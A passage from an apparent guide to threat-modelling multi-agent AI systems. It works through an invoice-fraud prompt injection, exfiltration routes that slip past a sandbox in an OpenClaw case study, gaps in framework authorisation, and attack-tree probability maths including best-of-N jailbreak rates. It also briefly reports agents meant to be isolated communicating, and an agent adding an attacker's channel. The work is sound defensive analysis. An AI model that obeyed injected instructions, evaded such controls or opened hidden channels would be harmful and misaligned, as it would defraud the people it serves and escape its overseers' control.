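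Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such losses because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents that do fewer things more safely. This approach suits paying invoices better than most office work, because the work is usually repetitive and the company can send exceptions to a person.

### After a tool or permission changes

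Hardy's compiler was correct when its authors wrote it. It became unsafe when someone gave it permission to write in its own directory, without changing the code that handled users' files. A new permission can similarly reopen a branch in the tree of an agent that nobody has touched. The analyst can prepare for this by recording why each branch was removed:

| Removed branch | Reason for removing it | Restore it if |
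|---|---|---|
| Reader pays the attacker directly | Reader has no payment permission | Reader gets any tool that can move money |
| Payer pays an unregistered account | Payer may pay only registered accounts | Someone relaxes Payer's limit |
| The attacker's account enters the register through an agent | Only finance staff can edit the register | Any agent gets permission to edit it |

When the company adds a tool, the analyst first works out which types of action it can perform. A mistake at this step can let attacks through. All the stealthy attacks that got past Muruaga's rules in Agent Security Bench used two tools that sent data out but were labelled "write". With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked them.

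The analyst then recalculates the union of permissions from every point where an attacker's text can enter, including the new tool's results. A new connection between agents requires the same work even if no permission has changed, because it can let the text reach more agents. Any restored branch may also create new joins, which need the usual comparison of sender, channel, authority and content.

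Finally, the analyst checks the new permission in combination with the old ones. Muruaga's rules for AgentDojo's banking tests sort 13 tools into six types of action and prohibit five of the 15 possible pairs of types. A seventh type would add six more pairs. Muruaga suggests starting from the outcomes the company wants to prevent and finding the shortest sequence of actions that produces each one. That keeps the work manageable, but it produces no rule for an outcome missing from the list.

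Removing a permission usually takes less work, since an agent that can do less generally gives an attacker less to use. Permissions that people use to repair damage are an exception. If the company stopped finance staff from correcting the register, a false entry would stay there longer, and the attacker would have more time to send an invoice.

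## Checking what the platform enforces

The branches removed in the previous section stay out of the tree only if software outside the model blocks the forbidden calls. For each branch, the analyst needs to find that software and check that it works in the company's own installation.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, apply the same idea to whole systems. They assume an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. A system is well governed only if that agent still cannot exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential belonging to another part of the system. Its actions must also leave a record of who delegated them. Filters that look for injected text cannot meet this standard, because they only make a hijack less likely.

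The analyst can test a removed branch by replacing the model with a short script that makes the forbidden call. A real model might not make that call, and a missing control would then look like a working one. Dantuluri and Sundi used a scripted agent for a similar reason when they tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The analyst should run the test on a copy of the real configuration, since the same software can block calls in one installation and only log them in another.

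### Five places to block a step

| Enforcement point | What passes through it | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | Proposed tool calls, their arguments and their results | A call, before it runs | Later effects of programs and remote services |
| Tool gateway | Calls that agents send through it | Calls outside the caller's permissions | Calls that take another route |
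| Sandbox | File and network access by the programs inside it | Forbidden connections and file changes | Tools that run outside it |
| Credential service | Requests for credentials | Credentials that are too broad or that someone has revoked | Misuse of a valid credential |
| Message protocol | Messages between agents | Messages from unknown senders or in the wrong format | False or planted content in a genuine message |

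The harness is the software that runs an agent's loop and handles approval requests. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, consider it the natural place for enforcement because every action the model starts passes through it. They built a security add-on, also called AGATE, for three harnesses, and found that each gave the add-on a different degree of control. DeepSeek Harness let it veto a call. The connection they evaluated in OpenCode could only record a finding while the call went ahead. OpenClaw can support a veto if the harness waits for the add-on's answer, but they measured it in a mode that only records.

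An analyst who reads that "the harness checks all tool calls" should ask whether the check can stop a call and what happens if the check crashes. In the DeepSeek configuration that Zhang and colleagues evaluated, a crash in the check blocked the call, but in the recording mode the call continued.

A tool gateway, like Muruaga's in the previous section, has a simpler weakness. If Payer's files include the bank's password, a hijacked Payer may be able to contact the bank directly, and even perfect gateway rules would have no effect on that payment.

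A credential service issues tokens, which agents present to tools as proof of what they may do. The service can limit each token's scope and lifetime, but it isn't involved in the calls that follow, so the tool or gateway has to check the token each time.

Red Hat (2025) explains that Agent2Agent handles an agent's identity in the web request that carries a message, not in the message itself. Agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol, which does not specify how. Payer can therefore establish that a request came from Coordinator, but not where Coordinator got the account number.

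Agent2Agent also does not define what each agent may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the specification's statement that authorisation boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol". The protocol standardises when an agent asks for authorisation, but what that authorisation permits depends on the developers, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol. Using Agent2Agent is therefore not a reason to remove any branch that depends on a permission.

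In *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, Huang and Habler (2025) analysed an early version of the protocol. They list forged Agent Cards (the public files in which agents describe themselves), altered messages and attacks that force agents to use an older, weaker version. Among other defences, they recommend digital signatures on messages. Signatures would rule out a branch in which an outsider changes the account number between Coordinator and Payer, but they would not stop the invoice attack.

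### The OpenClaw case

Van hamme and colleagues show how a control can work as intended and still leave a risk unchanged. They applied MATRA to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with one agent and many tools. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking business instructs the assistant through Telegram, a messaging app. The assistant also answers customers' emails. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and query the database of customer details, bookings and invoices.

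Van hamme and colleagues identified nine harmful outcomes and rated the impact of eight of them as high. They examined three in detail, all involving the database.

In the first, a malicious customer steals other customers' data by sending a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The assistant follows the instructions, looking up the records and sending them out in a single turn. On MATRA's scale from 1 to 9, the risk is Very High (9).

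The developer could respond by running the assistant's commands in a container, a closed environment that here has no network connection. The tree below gives the likelihood that each way of sending the data would still succeed:

```
Customer data leaves the company  [AND]
├─ The attacker manipulates the assistant
└─ The assistant sends the data out  [OR]
   ├─ A command contacts an outside server        Low
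   ├─ The assistant emails the data               High
   ├─ Telegram loads an image from a link
   │  that contains the data                      High
   └─ Someone clicks a link that contains
      the data                                    Moderate
```

The container blocks the first route. However, the messaging tool runs outside the container, so the assistant can still send email. It can also put the data in an image address, which the Telegram app will contact automatically when it displays the reply. The attacker needs only one route, so the risk remains at 9.

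Two further controls reduce it to Moderate (3): a list of permitted email recipients, and software that removes or rewrites links containing data before a reply reaches Telegram. The chance of manipulating the assistant stays high because it has to read customers' emails.

Anyone copying this design should check whether the assistant's browser needs limits of its own, because it also runs outside the container and neither of the added controls restricts it. The analysis also assumes that the assistant can still query the database from inside a container with no network. That would require a special connection, such as a shared local socket, and the analyst should find out what else can use it.

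In the second outcome, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the assistant reads, and the assistant runs a query so demanding that it shuts down the booking service. The third is an accident, the faulty command from an earlier section that cancels bookings customers have already paid for. The container helps with neither, since the assistant needs the database to do its work. The table compares all three:

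| Outcome | Original risk | With the container | Effective control | Risk with that control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Very High (9) | Very High (9) | Permitted recipients and cleaned output | Moderate (3) |
| Booking service shut down | Very High (9) | Very High (9) | Limits on query time, cost and connections | Moderate (3) |
| Booking records corrupted | High (6) | High (6) | Read-only access to the database | Moderate (3) |

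Van hamme and colleagues conclude that a control has to operate at the layer where the harm occurs. Read-only access protects against corrupted records because the database rejects every change. But it also prevents the assistant from cancelling the unpaid bookings, as the developer had asked it to do. Where the business needs such changes, they suggest having a person confirm each one before the database makes it permanent.

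The finding about where each tool runs is more reliable than the scores, because another analyst can check it. It also applies to the invoice system, where putting Payer in a container without network access would not prevent the theft if the payment tool ran outside the container.

### What agent frameworks enforce by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a package of ready-made code for running models, calling tools and passing tasks between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether four widely used systems would contain a hijacked agent without extra work by the developer. They considered four threats:

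- Confused deputy: the problem from the previous section, triggered by planted content.
- Token theft: an attacker steals an agent's credential and uses it elsewhere.
- Privilege escalation: planted content makes an agent obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over an agent that received more authority than its task required.

From these threats they derived eight requirements. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default, and all four threats succeed. The fourth system, the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, meets some:

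| Requirement | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|
| Every delegation traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| A credential works only for its intended holder | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegations | No |
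| Software outside the model decides what is allowed | Partly |

The protocol ties each token to one server, so a stolen token is useless at any other. This partly protects against token theft, but the other three threats remain. The entries for changing keys, revocation and logging are uncertain, because the protocol's ratings on all three differ in a second table in the same paper.

The evidence also varies between systems. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with the scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the Model Context Protocol specification. They report that a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so the results do not reveal a bug. Given these results, an analyst who finds "built with LangGraph" in the architecture documents has no reason yet to remove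 a branch, and should look for the check that the company's own developers added.

A good specification doesn't guarantee a good installation either. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

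Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every call. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions, expires quickly and is tied to the receiving agent. The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under a single shared credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

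These results support the basic design, but they come from a small prototype. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the frameworks, tested it with a live model, or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The average of 1.5 actions also reflects how narrowly they defined each task. The broker stops a confused deputy only where the attacker's goal lies outside the delegated task. If Payer's token allowed payments of up to €10,000 to any account, the broker would approve the payment to the attacker.

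### Effects beyond the harness's view

Unlike the broker, AGATE checks where the data in a call came from. It applies fixed rules without consulting a language model. First, it checks whether the system's operator or a genuine user approval authorises the call. An approval covers only the exact arguments that the user saw and by default lasts for 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE then compares the call with text the agent read earlier to detect outside material that is about to cross a protected boundary. It also blocks a few known dangerous types of command.

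In one test, a file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the call when the operator had not listed the refund tool as allowed, because text in a file does not count as approval. If the operator had broadly allowed the tool, the call would have passed the authorisation check, leaving only the check on the data. This second case applies to Payer, which has standing permission to make payments.

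The check on data can fail when an agent rewrites the text. In an email-deletion test, AGATE blocked the first attempt because the call matched material from an outside source. The agent then changed the arguments, and the second call reached the simulated deletion tool. An analyst should therefore lower a branch's likelihood because of text matching, but not remove the branch.

Zhang and colleagues compared 12 business scenarios on two harnesses. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, the agents made the call the researchers were looking for in all 12 scenarios. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, they made it in 2, and one of those calls carried out the legitimate task. The researchers do not attribute the difference to blocking alone, because the harnesses and their instructions also differed.

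The rules also interfered with ordinary work. AGATE blocked eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five involved legitimate reuse of text, two were mistaken matches on file names and one followed the configured rule correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Even a perfect check at the harness covers only what passes through it. A complete log of tool calls can still miss some of their effects, because a call can start a program or a remote process that keeps running after the tool has reported success. In an audit of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues matched all 37 tool calls with the harness's own records, but they also found an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no event recorded for it.

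Suppose Payer's payment tool can also set up standing orders. After one call from Payer, the bank sends money every month without another call for the harness to check, so blocking Payer after the first payment would not stop the later ones. The analyst should add a leaf for the later payments and look for a control at the bank, such as a limit on standing orders.

Attackers may also switch to another tool when one becomes unavailable. After the operators of an OpenClaw installation restricted command execution, the number of attacks that succeeded through tools for reading rose from 3 to 8. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the figures cannot show how many switched tools. The increase is still a reason to recheck the other branches under an OR node whenever a control closes one.

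### When the next agent belongs to another organisation

Suppose the company hires an outside firm to check suppliers' bank details. Coordinator sends a supplier's name and account number to the firm's agent, Verifier, which reports whether they match. The company cannot draw Verifier's tree because it doesn't know what Verifier reads, which tools it has or who else can influence it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this cross-organisational opacity. Each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary. The report distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can easily misjudge which kind it has, for example by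 believing that it deals with human suppliers when some of them already use agents. This changes little for Reader, because the tree already treats every email as if a stranger had sent it.

The safest default is to treat whatever Verifier sends as if the attacker had written it:

```
Coordinator accepts the attacker's account as verified  [AND]
├─ Verifier confirms the attacker's account  ← assume possible
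└─ Coordinator acts on the confirmation
```

Under this assumption, paying for Verifier does not remove any branch, although it may well make the theft less likely. It can also add a branch, because a free-text reply could carry new instructions to Coordinator. Reid and colleagues recommend treating links and service addresses from another organisation's agent as content, never as control. Coordinator may read an address that Verifier sends, but the platform should block the connection unless the company has already approved that service.

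The other option is to rely on stated assurances. A general promise that Verifier is secure is of little use, because the analyst cannot compare it with a leaf. More specific assurances might look like this:

| Assurance from the firm | What it would rule out | How the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier uses only bank records and ignores instructions in requests | Planted text that persuades Verifier to confirm an account | Joint tests with planted text |
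| Verifier replies only "match" or "no match" | New instructions in the reply | The company's platform rejects anything else |
| "Match" means that the bank confirms the supplier owns the account | Coordinator mistaking a check of the number's format for proof of ownership | A shared definition in the contract |
| The firm gives notice before changing Verifier's model, tools or sources | Reliance on outdated tests | A notice clause and regular retesting |

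The definition matters because organisations can share a message format without agreeing on what its fields mean. Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations. They also recommend having each participant sign a record of its agents' actions, but a signature only commits the signer to the record's accuracy and does not prove that the actions took place.

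The company can enforce only the second assurance in the table by itself. The others depend on the firm's conduct, and a contract gives the company a claim after the loss but doesn't block the payment. It would be better to mark the leaves that rely on these other assurances as "assumed blocked" and name the assurance beside each one, so that the analyst knows which branches to restore if the firm withdraws it.

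Permissions can also go out of date during a transaction. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while negotiations continue. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer cannot reverse the deal unilaterally and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A branch that depends on a spending limit should therefore stay in the tree unless the platform checks the limit when the agent commits to a deal. A waiting period before the deal becomes final would give people another chance to stop it.

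### Undocumented channels and later changes

A data-flow diagram can also be wrong about the company's own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. The analyst therefore has to test the assumption that two agents with no arrow between them can't communicate. The analyst can start by listing every service that more than one agent can use, whatever its intended purpose, and checking whether information from one agent can reach another through it.

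Agents may also gain new channels while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which an injection led an OpenClaw agent to add a chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. If an agent can change its own connections, the diagram shows only the ones it started with. The analyst can rule out other connections only if the platform limits agents to a fixed list.

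A finished threat model can become invalid even if nobody changes an agent's permissions. These changes to the platform should prompt another check:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| An update to the harness, framework or default settings | Whether checks still block calls, and what happens if a check crashes |
| A tool moves outside the sandbox, or the sandbox gains network access | Every branch removed because of the sandbox |
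| A new app displays the agents' output | Whether it opens links or loads images automatically |
| A new route to a tool avoids the gateway | Every branch removed because of the gateway |
| Tokens last longer, cover more actions or pass between agents | Branches that depend on limited credentials |
| The message protocol changes version or accepts an older one | How agents prove their identity and who decides what they may do |
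| Several agents gain access to the same service | Pairs of agents with no arrow between them |
| Another organisation changes its agent or its terms | Every leaf marked "assumed blocked" on the strength of its assurances |

Dantuluri and Sundi tie their findings to exact versions, such as LangGraph 1.2.10, and advise rechecking the entries for the Model Context Protocol as its specification changes. A company can likewise record the software version, the settings and the date of the last scripted test beside each removed branch. It should rerun the test after every update, and also at regular intervals because a cloud provider or partner may change its software without notice.

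## Calculating likelihood and cost across the joined tree

The branches that remain after the permission and platform checks are attacks that could happen. An analyst who cannot deal with them all at once needs to know which are most likely and which cost the attacker least. The analyst can pass costs and probabilities from the leaves to the root in the same way as MATRA's ratings. The arithmetic is easy, but the results can be badly wrong where branches share a leaf or the attacker can try more than once.

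### Choosing what to calculate

The question "What does this attack cost?" is too vague to answer with a tree. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that it does not specify whose costs to count or whether to report the lowest, highest or average. An analyst has to settle the first before putting values on the leaves, and the second before combining the branches of an OR. A question about probability needs less detail, because if the attacker succeeds with probability p, the defender succeeds with probability 1 − p.

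Each type of value has its own rule for each gate. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg list the common ones:

| Value at the root | At an OR | At an AND |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Take the lowest | Add |
| Shortest time, if steps can overlap | Take the lowest | Take the highest |
| Shortest time, if steps happen one after another | Take the lowest | Add |
| Highest probability | Take the highest | Multiply |

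The last row assumes that the attacker tries only one branch of each OR node. An attacker who tries every branch is more likely to succeed. If the branches are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their failure probabilities.

The attacker's cost is a poor guide for the invoice attack. Suppose it costs €20 to prepare a convincing email (all the invoice figures in this section are invented). Reader, Coordinator and Payer carry out the other steps, so the remaining leaves cost the attacker nothing and the whole attack costs €20. It would still cost €20 if the company added five more agents to the chain. Probability is more useful here, because any of the agents might fail to pass the instruction on.

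### One forged badge or two

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's office break-in, in which one forged badge opens both a turnstile and a door, shows how a shared leaf upsets the calculation. With their costs added, the tree looks like this:

```
Enter the office  [AND]
├─ Pass the turnstile  [OR]
│  ├─ Distract the guard       $30
│  └─ Forge a badge            $100  (shared leaf)
└─ Get through the door  [OR]
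   ├─ Forge a badge            $100  (shared leaf)
   └─ Follow an employee in    $80
```

Working upwards, an analyst would add $30 for the cheapest way past the turnstile to $80 for the cheapest way through the door and get $110. That total is correct if the attacker would have to forge a separate badge for each. But one forged badge is enough for both, and it costs $100. The analyst would miss this because forging a badge is not the cheapest way past either obstacle on its own, so they would discard it at both OR gates.

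The two figures $30 and $80 no longer contain the information needed to find the right answer. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg therefore have the lower part of the tree pass on four figures, one for each combination of outcomes:

| Attacker passes the turnstile | Attacker gets through the door | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0 |
| No | Yes | $80 |
| Yes | No | $30 |
| Yes | Yes | $100 |

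They write this as the vector (0, 80, 30, 100). The AND gate at the top requires both outcomes, so its cost is the last entry, $100. If it were an OR gate, its cost would be the lowest of the last three entries, $30.

The same applies to joins between agents. If two outputs of Reader's tree depend on the same email, the team responsible for Reader should pass on the values for every combination of those outputs. A separate value for each output is enough only if the outputs share no dependencies.

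The vector doubles in length with each output, so ten outputs need 1,024 entries. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg suggest dividing the tree where few events cross from one part to the next. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) instead converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no choices. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the diagram, which can grow exponentially with the tree. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every large tree. For three agents and one or two shared leaves, an analyst can do the calculation by hand.

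### The probability of one attack

The invoice attack has four leaves, and the attacker needs all of them:

| Leaf | Probability, given the steps before it | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Reader opens the attacker's email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reader copies the instruction into its summary | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coordinator treats the instruction as a task | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Payer carries out the request | 0.5 | 0.03 |

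One email therefore succeeds with probability 0.03. These values keep the arithmetic simple, but they are probably too low for a plausible invoice, because the agents copy changes of bank details and request payments as part of their normal work.

In the second column, Coordinator's 0.3 has to be the probability that it obeys an instruction Reader has already copied. A team that tested Coordinator separately, on a mixed set of malicious summaries, could get quite a different number.

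Suppose half of the attacker's emails are well written and half are crude. Reader copies the instruction from 80% of the well-written ones and none of the crude ones, which gives the 0.4 in the table. Coordinator would obey 60% of summaries based on well-written emails and none based on crude ones, so testing it separately on equal numbers of both would give a probability of 0.3. But Reader never passes on instructions from crude emails, so the correct figure for the tree is 0.6. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.06, twice the 0.03 that separate testing would have given.

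The error can also go the other way, because Reader might shorten the instruction so much that Coordinator does not act on it, even though Coordinator would have obeyed the original text. The safest way to get the right values is to feed each agent the actual output of the agent before it.

### A second agent reads the same email

Suppose the company adds Checker, an agent that reads the same emails as Reader and writes its own summaries. A spam filter either passes an email to both agents or blocks it from both. Checker, like Reader, copies the instruction from 40% of the attacker's emails that it opens. Each agent therefore has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability of receiving the attacker's email and copying the instruction.

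If Coordinator acts only when the summaries agree, the attacker has to fool both agents. If Coordinator acts on either summary, fooling one is enough. The table shows three ways to calculate the result:

| Assumption | Neither copies | Only Reader copies | Only Checker copies | Both copy | At least one copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two branches are independent | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
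| They share the email but react independently | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| They share the email and always react alike | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An analyst who drew the email as two separate leaves would get the result in the first row. In the second row, the email arrives with probability 0.5 and both agents copy the instruction with probability 0.4 × 0.4, which gives 0.08. In the third row, any email that fools Reader also fools Checker, so requiring two summaries adds no protection.

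Each agent copies the instruction with probability 0.2 in all three rows, so the company could not tell which row is correct by testing the agents separately. It has to give both agents the same emails and count how often they fail together.

Ignoring what the branches share makes the system look safer than it is at gates where the attacker must fool both agents, and more dangerous than it is where fooling one is enough. If Coordinator and Payer behave as before, requiring two summaries appears to reduce the probability of a fraudulent payment from 0.03 to 0.006. When the calculation accounts for the shared email, the probability falls only to 0.012, and if the agents always react alike, it stays at 0.03.

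Most real pairs of agents probably lie somewhere between the second row and the third. If q is the probability that each agent copies the instruction from an email it has opened, and φ is the correlation between their reactions, then:

```
Both copy          = 0.5 × (q² + φ × q × (1 − q))
At least one does  = 0.5 × (2q − q² − φ × q × (1 − q))
```

With q = 0.4 and φ = 0.5, the results are 0.14 and 0.26.

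*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions, and that both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 1.1%. One judge combined with a layer of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Nobody was adapting the actions to get past the checks, so these figures might not hold against a real attacker. They still suggest that the company would gain more from checking account numbers with ordinary software than from adding a second language model.

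Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also show how to calculate an exact probability for a tree with shared leaves. The analyst lists every combination of successful and failed leaves that reaches the root, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds the results. This handles the shared email correctly, but it treats different leaves as independent, so it would miss any tendency for Reader and Checker to be fooled by the same wording. The analyst can add that tendency to the tree. If the two agents always react alike, one shared leaf, "the wording fools this model", replaces the separate leaves in which each agent copies the instruction.

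### Fifty emails

A fraudster can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^K
```

With p = 0.03, the probability that at least one of fifty emails succeeds is 0.78. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, although the attack itself is no more effective. The paper warns that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

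How much the attempts differ also matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that near-duplicates, independently generated variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. Fifty copies of the same email may achieve little more than one if the agents respond to it in much the same way each time.

For each leaf, an analyst can check whether a new email gives the attacker a new chance at that step. Suppose Coordinator's response depends entirely on how the company has configured it, with a 0.3 chance that it lets these instructions through in every email and a 0.7 chance that it lets them through in none. The other three steps are new each time and together succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. One email still succeeds with probability 0.03, but fifty emails now succeed with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^50), or about 0.30, and further emails would hardly increase it.

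Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied such differences in jailbreaks. They gave each harmful request its own success probability and assumed that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is approximately:

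```
1 − C × N^(−α)
```

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls as a power of N, much more slowly than the exponential fall in the simple formula. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra attempts help less.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, and were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks on a single attempt can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the text was at first less successful than another attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Their data come from jailbreaks of single models, so the curve for a chain of agents could look different. The reversal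 is still a good reason to measure success rates at several numbers of attempts before deciding which branch is worse.

Limiting the number of attempts can help more than making each one harder. If the company halved the success probability to 0.015, at least one of fifty independent emails would still succeed with probability 0.53. If it left the probability at 0.03 but blocked a sender after three suspicious invoices, the probability of at least one success would be 0.09. The attacker could get around the block by using new addresses, so the company would need some way to link them, such as a shared account number.

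A successful fraud email can bring the attacker up to €10,000. At a success probability of 0.03, each email earns €300 on average and costs €20. Even if the company cut that probability to a tenth, the average return would be €30, which is still more than the email costs.

### Attackers who change course after a failure

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning, but an attacker may keep what an earlier attempt achieved. Suppose each email has a 0.2 chance of getting the attacker's account number into the supplier file, and each invoice sent after that has a 0.15 chance of payment. If a single email had to achieve both, it would succeed with probability 0.03, and the attacker would need about 33 emails on average. But because the false entry stays in the file, the attacker needs on average about five emails to plant it and seven invoices to get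 paid, or about 12 attempts in total.

Attackers can also switch between routes as they learn what works. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, model this with a network of controls, such as firewalls or logins. The attacker must pass some controls in sequence, while others offer alternative routes. Each attempt at a control takes a fixed time. The chance of success may fall after each failure but never rises, and after a set number of failures the control locks the attacker out. The attacker sees the result of every attempt and can move to any other control within reach. A failed attack is worth nothing, and a successful one is worth e^(−λT), where T is the total time taken and λ sets how fast the value falls with time.

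Such a network allows an enormous number of strategies, but Tan and colleagues prove that the best one is simply to always attempt the available control with the highest index. A control's index reflects an attempt's chance of success, the time it takes and the value of what lies behind the control. It measures how good the attacker's other options would have to be to justify abandoning that control. A failed attempt lowers the control's index, and the attacker should switch once another control's index is higher.

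In one of the paper's examples, the attacker can take a slow but certain route, which takes 2.5 units of time, or a risky one. The risky route begins with a step that takes 1 unit, always succeeds and opens up 20 further controls. The attacker can attempt each of these once, in 0.1 units of time and with a 10% chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. With λ = 1, the slow route is worth 0.0821 and the best strategy, which begins with the risky route, is worth 0.1769.

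An analyst who drew a separate copy of the first step for each of the 20 controls would wrongly conclude that the attacker had to repeat it after every failure. The slow route would then look better. This is the same mistake as in the forged badge example, but with time instead of money. A false entry in the supplier file is like the first step, because the attacker can follow it with many invoices. If the analyst repeats the step of planting that entry under every invoice, the tree will make this route look less attractive to the attacker than it is.

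The rule is also quick to calculate. A standard solver failed to finish within 15 minutes on any of the test networks, while Tan and colleagues' method computed the indices for each in under 15 seconds. They use the results to divide a fixed amount of delay among the controls to slow down the best possible attacker.

The model fits agents only partly. Tan and colleagues assume that an attacker's chance of success does not rise with repeated attempts, but it would rise for an attacker who learns from each rejection how to write a better email. Each control can also appear only once in the network, so the model cannot represent one email that serves two separate branches. It also cannot represent an AND gate whose steps can happen in any order. The attack on the supplier file contains such a gate, because Reader can write the summary and update the file in either order. Tan and colleagues show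 that allowing these gates as well as alternatives makes finding the best strategy weakly NP-hard.

The attacker in the invoice system also sees less than the attacker in the model. A stranger cannot look inside the supplier file and may learn only whether the money arrived. The company can keep it that way by not sending automatic replies that explain why it rejected an invoice.

### How the MATRA rule compares

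Van hamme and colleagues avoid these calculations in MATRA by taking the highest rating among alternative vectors and the lowest among objectives that must all succeed. Applying the same rule to probabilities shows where it loses information.

For the invoice attack, the lowest of the four values is 0.3, ten times the actual probability of 0.03. The rule doesn't account for the length of the chain. If the company added six more steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the probability would fall below 0.0005, but the lowest value would still be 0.3. This hardly matters in Van hamme and colleagues' example, where every scenario has just two objectives, but a joined tree can easily have a dozen steps in a row.

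With alternative routes, the rule errs in the other direction and gives too low a probability. Suppose an attacker has ten independent routes to the same harm, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The rule gives 0.1, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds at least once with probability 0.65. Closing one route would reduce this only to 0.61, and the rule would still give 0.1.

In the Reader and Checker example, the rule gives 0.20 whether the attacker has to fool both agents or only one, which matches the row in which they always react alike. In general, taking the highest and lowest values assumes that failures coincide as much as possible. It therefore underestimates both the value of a second check that works differently from the first and the risk to a system with many separate ways in.

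For chains of agents, the pessimism is often an advantage. An analyst who multiplies guesses will get a very small number from any long chain, even if the later agents forward whatever they receive. With the lowest rating, at least, adding agents that check nothing doesn't reduce the estimated likelihood. The error with alternative routes is more dangerous because it understates risk. Reviewing the full set of vectors, as Van hamme and colleagues recommend, should reveal a case like the ten routes, but they say this only partly solves the problem. A simple improvement would be to write the number of separate moderate routes next to each OR and raise the rating when there are several.

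### When coarse ratings are the better choice

Small errors in the leaves can produce very large errors at the root. If each of the four values in the invoice attack could be half or double the estimate, the probability for one email would range from 0.002 to 0.48. For fifty independent emails, it would range from 0.09 to almost 1. Reporting the result as 0.03 would suggest more precision than the analyst has.

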